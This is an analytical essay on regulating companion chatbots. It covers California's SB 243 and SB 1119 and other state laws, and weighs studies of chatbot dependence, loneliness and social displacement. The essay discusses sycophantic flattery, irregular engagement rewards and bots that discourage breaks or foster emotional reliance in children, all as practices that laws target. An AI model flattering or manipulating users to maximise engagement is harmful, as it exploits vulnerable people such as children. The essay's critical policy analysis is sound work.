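The July 2025 version of SB 243 contained a clause very close to Halpern's proposal. It would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions". The clause also covered encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates", which is much broader, so even a friendly follow-up question from a bot might have violated it.

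The rewards clause was dropped from the bill. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) records that the Assembly significantly narrowed the bill and removed its independent audits. It also reproduces the Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection to the clause. The trade groups' objections that July had focused on other matters, including the definition of a companion chatbot, the audits and users' right to sue.

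The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains no rule about rewards. It requires companies to have a protocol for suicidal users and to disclose that a bot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Halpern welcomed the law as a first step that set "some guard rails", although it lacked the rule she had called most important a year earlier.

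California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, in 2025. It would have kept companion chatbots from children if the bots were foreseeably capable of certain harmful conduct. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300* (2026), he feared that the bill could unintentionally amount to a total ban for minors. SB 300, a follow-up bill that the committee considered in January 2026, dealt with sexual material and did not address engagement techniques.

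Newsom signed a broader law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, and its main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), children's accounts must by default limit a session to one hour and total use to two hours a day. Push notifications and the bot's memory of earlier conversations must be off, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop bots from discouraging breaks, simulating romantic interest in a child or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

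The law's list of forbidden conduct does not include irregular rewards, but turning off notifications and memory would still remove two ways a bot can surprise a child with attention. The final version of the law also covers praise or flattery that is excessive for the context, whatever the company intended. An earlier draft defined sycophancy as validating users for the "primary purpose or effect" of optimising engagement, so regulators would have had to prove one or the other.

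These protections are for children, so they would not cover the older adults with cognitive problems or the adults with OCD whom Halpern also worries about. They are also less direct than California's new rules for social media. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed a law the same day requiring platforms either to drop features such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or to keep those users out.

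Other states have come closer to Halpern's proposal. Bernstein cites a March 2026 Washington State law that prohibits manipulative engagement features. The April 2026 version of Colorado's HB 1263, which ITIF cites, prohibits points or rewards given at unpredictable intervals and meant to encourage engagement.

### Parental controls or product recalls

ITIF prefers parental controls to Colorado's rule. It argues that a feature that harms one child may be valuable for another, and that parents can judge this better than legislators. For example, an educational companion that celebrates a good test result is using a reward. ITIF would let parents restrict rewards, flattery and time themselves. It also warns that courts may strike down compulsory time limits on free speech grounds, and that children can get around them by opening another account.

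ITIF's defence of flattery is weaker. ITIF cites the *Science* study as proof that users prefer sycophantic AI even when its advice is bad, and concludes that without sycophancy, chatbots would lose much of their appeal. But a preference for bad advice is a reason for concern, particularly when the user is a child. ITIF itself accepts that random tokens and daily log-in rewards exploit children's inability to recognise manipulation.

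Bernstein replies that minors routinely get around parental controls and that companies have little incentive to enforce them. ITIF sees much the same problem with time limits. Controls also depend on a parent who knows about the chatbot and has time to manage it, and the children most attached to a bot may not have such a parent. SB 1119 is a compromise between the two positions, because it starts every child with strict settings and lets a parent relax them.

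Bernstein wants to go considerably further and regulate companion chatbots as the United States regulates drugs and medical devices. Regulators now treat software as a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. She would have them look at its actual effect on health instead. This would close the gap Halpern complains of, in which a companion company avoids scrutiny by disclaiming any medical role. It would also matter less whether a company deliberately designed its bot to hook users. Bernstein argues that competition keeps any one company from making its bot less engaging on its own, so the same minimum standard has to bind them all.

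Halpern proposes recalls for chatbots already on sale. She says that what legislators and advocates call bans on companion chatbots for minors are really recalls, because a company could bring its product back after showing that the product was safe. New products would need approval before launch, and their makers would have to show that the products had working safeguards, did not foster excessive use and did not displace human relationships. The last condition would be especially hard to meet, because a short trial could not show whether people saw less of their friends after years of using a bot.

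## Do chatbots make users dependent and replace human relationships?

Halpern expects chatbots to displace human relationships. She thinks adults will give bots time they would otherwise spend with family and friends. She expects teenagers with social anxiety to confide in a bot because it is easier, and to miss the uncomfortable practice of talking to their peers. She also thinks health systems and schools will choose bots because they cost less than people.

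Most of the research is about adults' private lives, and very little of it includes teenagers. Even if it showed that heavy users see less of their friends, that would not be evidence about school budgets.

### Bots in schools

On Depresh Mode, Halpern said that some companies give schools their bots for free because schools have little money for mental health services or for the group activities that get anxious children back among other people. She said a "Harvard Business Letter" had called this a brilliant long-term profit strategy, because children who get used to bots will be "customers for life". She gave no title or date for the letter and did not name the companies.

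Halpern wants a rule against giving schoolchildren bots that claim to empathise, and says schools should pay human therapists instead. Sherry Turkle goes further in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication and argues that children should not use relational AI at all. A child may have nothing to compare with a bot's promise to be "always on your side", whereas an adult can compare it with a friend who stocked the refrigerator after a death in the family.

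In the same publication, Alison Darcy, who founded Woebot, defends bots built for mental health. She says they use their relationship with users to get them through demanding exercises, whereas for companion apps the relationship is the product. But developers commonly measure this relationship with a questionnaire that asks whether users feel the chatbot cares about them. Even a therapy chatbot that keeps to CBT may therefore count as successful partly because it creates the impression of caring that Halpern objects to.

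A free bot displaces a therapist only if the school would otherwise employ one. Halpern offered no figures on this. Her rule would protect children in a school that was about to cut its counselling staff, but it might just remove the bot from a school that never had a counsellor.

### The 61% figure

Halpern supports her warning about young people by citing a 2022 Harvard study, which she said had found that 61% of adolescents and young adults in the United States were suffering from extreme loneliness "right now".

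The 61% figure comes from *Loneliness in America* (Weissbourd, Batanova and colleagues, 2021), an online survey of about 950 Americans in October 2020. It is the share of respondents aged 18 to 25 who reported "serious loneliness", meaning that they had felt lonely frequently or almost all the time in the previous four weeks. It does not cover adolescents under 18. In the same survey, 43% of young adults said they had become lonelier since the pandemic began. The researchers called the data preliminary.

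The same Harvard project ran another survey in May 2024. *What is Causing Our Epidemic of Loneliness* (Ross, 2024) reports that 24% of people aged 18 to 29 were frequently or always lonely, as were 29% of those aged 30 to 44. The two surveys differ too much to treat the drop from 61% to 24% as a trend, but the 61% figure did not describe young people well in 2024. The original survey was also conducted two years before ChatGPT was released, so it can't show how chatbots have affected people, though it can suggest how many might want a companion chatbot.

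### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The most detailed experiment on chatbots' effects is a four-week trial by MIT's Media Lab and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice. They also assigned each person to open-ended, personal (what are you most grateful for?) or non-personal (how did historical events shape technology?) conversations, making nine groups in all. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 completed the study.

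The researchers measured feelings of loneliness separately from socialisation (contact with family and friends). They also measured emotional dependence (distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it) and problematic use (compulsive use that damages other parts of life).

On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialised less. Both changes were tiny, with coefficients of −0.02. Because the study had no group without a chatbot, holidays or the time of year could explain the changes.

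The differences between groups are more informative. The table shows them in points on each scale, adjusted for people's starting scores and time spent chatting. The last column compares people whose daily use differed by one standard deviation, a common measure of variation.

| Outcome (scale) | Neutral voice vs text | Engaging voice vs text | Personal vs open-ended topics | Longer daily use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
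| Loneliness (1–4) | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Socialisation (0–5) | no clear difference | no clear difference | no clear difference | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence (1–5) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use (1–5) | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.03 | +0.04 |

Longer use was associated with worse results on all four measures, as Halpern would expect. But participants decided how long to talk beyond the five-minute minimum. Someone whose relationship broke up in the second week might see fewer people, feel lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot having caused any of these changes. Adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove this problem. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers would have to assign some people to five minutes a day and others to an hour.

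All the effects were also small. After the first week, the average score for emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes. About 72% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend hours a day with a bot they regard as a partner.

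People randomly assigned to have personal conversations or to use an emotionally expressive ("engaging") voice scored lower on dependence than the groups they were compared with. This fits poorly with Halpern's argument, because if simulated care makes people dependent, both should have increased dependence. Dependence also didn't follow how often the chatbot sounded empathetic. Its replies were empathetic at similar rates in text (47%) and in the engaging voice (43%), but text users were the most dependent and engaging-voice users the least.

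This does not refute Halpern, because the table compares people as if they had spent equal time with the chatbot. People talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. If an expressive voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, the comparison would miss that effect. The voices' advantages also faded among heavier users.

OpenAI published Fang and colleagues' trial together with another study, and the two are easy to confuse. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also reports automated checks for emotional content on more than 3 million ordinary ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional content, so averages could hide a serious problem in a small group. The platform analysis did not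 assign users to different conditions, so it cannot show how the conversations affected them.

### Replika against word games

A smaller trial, Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), did include a group that used no chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships.

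Replika users reported a stronger wish for company, support or someone to talk to after one and two weeks, but not after three. This could mean the chatbot made people more eager to see other people, or that it left them wanting something it could not provide.

Four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players who answered a follow-up survey said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users had kept chatting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites this as a complication for the idea that companion chatbots are inherently addictive. It is a good argument against calling them inherently addictive, but the researchers assigned the participants their activity and paid them to do it, whereas the people Halpern worries about sought out a companion. Also, few people would call continuing to play a word game emotional dependence.

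People can also become attached to a chatbot without becoming more dependent on it. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week experiment by Chandra and colleagues in which 89 people used chatbots for social and emotional purposes, while 60 others used AI as they normally would. The first group became more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it.

### What regular users say

People who choose companion chatbots often say they benefit. For *Chatbots as Social Companions* (2023), Guingrich and Graziano surveyed 82 regular Replika users, found through Reddit, and 135 British and American non-users in early 2023. On a scale from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful), users rated Replika's effect on their relationships with family and friends 4.8 on average. Non-users, asked to imagine having a relationship with the chatbot, gave an average of 3.8. One woman with complex post-traumatic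 stress disorder, who also had good human friends, wrote that Replika had made her a better communicator and had been there for her when humans were not.

These accounts show that displacement is not inevitable, but a forum of Replika enthusiasts is a poor place to find people whom Replika harmed, because those who gave it up in disgust have probably left. The difference between the groups may also be real, since someone with a full social life has more to lose by spending evenings with a bot than someone who would have spent them alone.

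Experiments by De Freitas and colleagues found that AI companions can reduce loneliness in the short term, and even limited contact seems to help. This is consistent with Halpern's argument, since she accepts that bots comfort people. We can't predict from relief after a conversation how a user's friendships will be a year later.

*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) suggests that time spent with a companion chatbot is a poor guide to a user's well-being. The researchers surveyed 404 adults, mostly Americans, who had used one at least weekly for a month. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness, but the association was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for personality, social network and problematic use. Only about 12% of users had first come for companionship, while curiosity and entertainment were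 more common reasons.

Liu and colleagues sorted the users into seven profiles. "Fulfilled Dependent Users", 18% of the sample, used chatbots heavily and scored high on problematic use, yet they were less lonely than average and said the bots had helped their social lives. "Lonely Moderate Users", 14%, scored about as high on problematic use but were lonely and socialised little. The profiles overlap so much that they are best treated as rough descriptions, and a single survey cannot show whether the lonely users were lonely before they started using chatbots.

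### Following users for a year

Two studies followed people for longer. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified 3,451 Reddit users who wrote about "my Replika" or "my Rep". They compared each user's posts from the year before and the year after that user first appeared in a Replika forum. They checked whether these posts had changed more than those of similar users who discussed Alexa or Google Assistant, or who discussed no AI assistants.

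Replika users came to write more about other people and expressed more emotion, including grief, but they also used more language about loneliness and suicidal thoughts. In interviews, 15 users of companion chatbots described rehearsing social situations and gaining confidence, though some relied on the bot too much or withdrew. The comparison groups make the evidence from Reddit posts stronger than a simple before-and-after study would, but matching can only account for differences that show up in those posts. If someone turned to Replika after a bereavement they had never mentioned on Reddit, the bereavement could explain the change.

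The most direct evidence that chatbots displace time with people comes from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 adult Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who engaged more with chatbots at the follow-up spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The link between chatbot use and time with people was modest. One standard deviation more interaction with chatbots went with about a sixth of a standard deviation less time with people.

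Zhang and colleagues asked about in-person contact only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether it had fallen. Their figures are about equally consistent with Halpern's account, in which talking to bots leads people to see less of their friends, and with the reverse, in which people talk to bots because they have fewer friends to see.

The same study supports her more clearly on how attachment develops. People who used Character.AI intensively at the start were more likely to use it for companionship a year later, even after controlling for whether companionship was their main reason for using it at first. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using it.

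### Teenagers

Halpern most wants to protect adolescents, but her claim about them has the least evidence. Their exposure is widespread, and Zhang and colleagues cite a national survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion.

The American Academy describes a study in which 17% of adolescents showed signs of reliance on AI companions at the start and 24% did at follow-up, particularly the more vulnerable ones. The Academy defines reliance as habitually using AI companions in place of human interaction, which is closer to Halpern's claim than any measure of screen time. The study does not establish that the bots caused the isolation. A teenager whom classmates already exclude has a reason to rely on a bot, and the share could also rise because the products became more popular.

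Bots may also help such a teenager. Halpern herself accepts a bot that helps someone with social anxiety rehearse ordering coffee. A boy could likewise use a bot as therapy homework, practising how to ask a classmate to lunch and then asking her. But if he keeps practising and never asks, he has used the bot to avoid her, and counting his hours with it would not show which of these he had done.

### Is it addiction?

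Researchers measure dependence mostly by questionnaire. Fang and colleagues adapted one about craving another person, replacing the person with a chatbot. They measured problematic use with a scale about ChatGPT, while Liu and colleagues adapted one about the internet. A high score on any of these is a warning sign but does not establish a diagnosis, and scores from different studies are not interchangeable.

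The American Academy says reliance on AI companions may resemble a behavioural addiction, but that there are no established formal criteria for diagnosing one. The "Fulfilled Dependent Users" are hard to classify because they score high on problematic use yet report good social lives. Many of them may not count as addicted if addiction requires serious harm, though some may if it only requires difficulty stopping. Addiction in that weaker sense is less alarming than Halpern makes it sound.

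Studying what happens when people lose a chatbot would give better evidence of dependence, but the Academy says no study has done this for language-model chatbots. Something like an accidental test occurred in 2023, when Replika's owner removed erotic content from the app after Italy imposed sanctions over children's possible exposure to it. Guingrich and Graziano report that bots began rebuffing users with whom they had previously exchanged erotic messages, and that some users felt as though they had been through a real breakup. Emotional dependence would predict this distress, but people also grieve when they lose a friend, and that grief isn't usually considered withdrawal.

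### When the alternative is no therapist

The strongest practical objection to Halpern is that many people who use chatbots for support are not giving up a human therapist. Kristen Johansson, one of the people in NPR's 2025 story, could not afford her therapist even at a reduced rate, and six months later the referrals she received had not led to a new one. A rule that made ChatGPT less comforting might leave her with less comfort without helping her find a therapist.

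Other people in the story had access to human therapy. Kevin Lynch had tried it alone and with his wife, but kept falling back into old patterns before he began rehearsing arguments with ChatGPT. The reporter, Windsor Johnston, has a human therapist and talks to a chatbot she calls Alice, which has helped her grieve for her husband and keeps her company at 2 a.m. She eventually showed Alice to her therapist, who was glad she had it between sessions. The chatbot doesn't seem to have replaced human relationships in either case, and Johnston's openness with her therapist removes one of Halpern's worries.

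Halpern's answer is about the health system more than the individual. On Depresh Mode, she asked what will be lost when bots become the economically preferable choice in a system that is "always trying to squeeze every dollar out of actual patient care". An insurer that can cite a $20 chatbot as an alternative has less reason to pay for a therapist, so a product that helps Johansson this year could make it harder for the next patient to find a human therapist. Similarly, when Turkle's colleagues say AI is necessary because there are no people for these jobs, she replies that the money going into AI could train people to do them.

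Neither shows that the money would go to therapists. Johansson had lost her therapist before she turned to ChatGPT, so weakening the chatbot would not reverse that loss. Halpern's argument is better directed at insurers, health systems and schools than at patients, because those institutions decide whether a bot supplements human care or replaces it.
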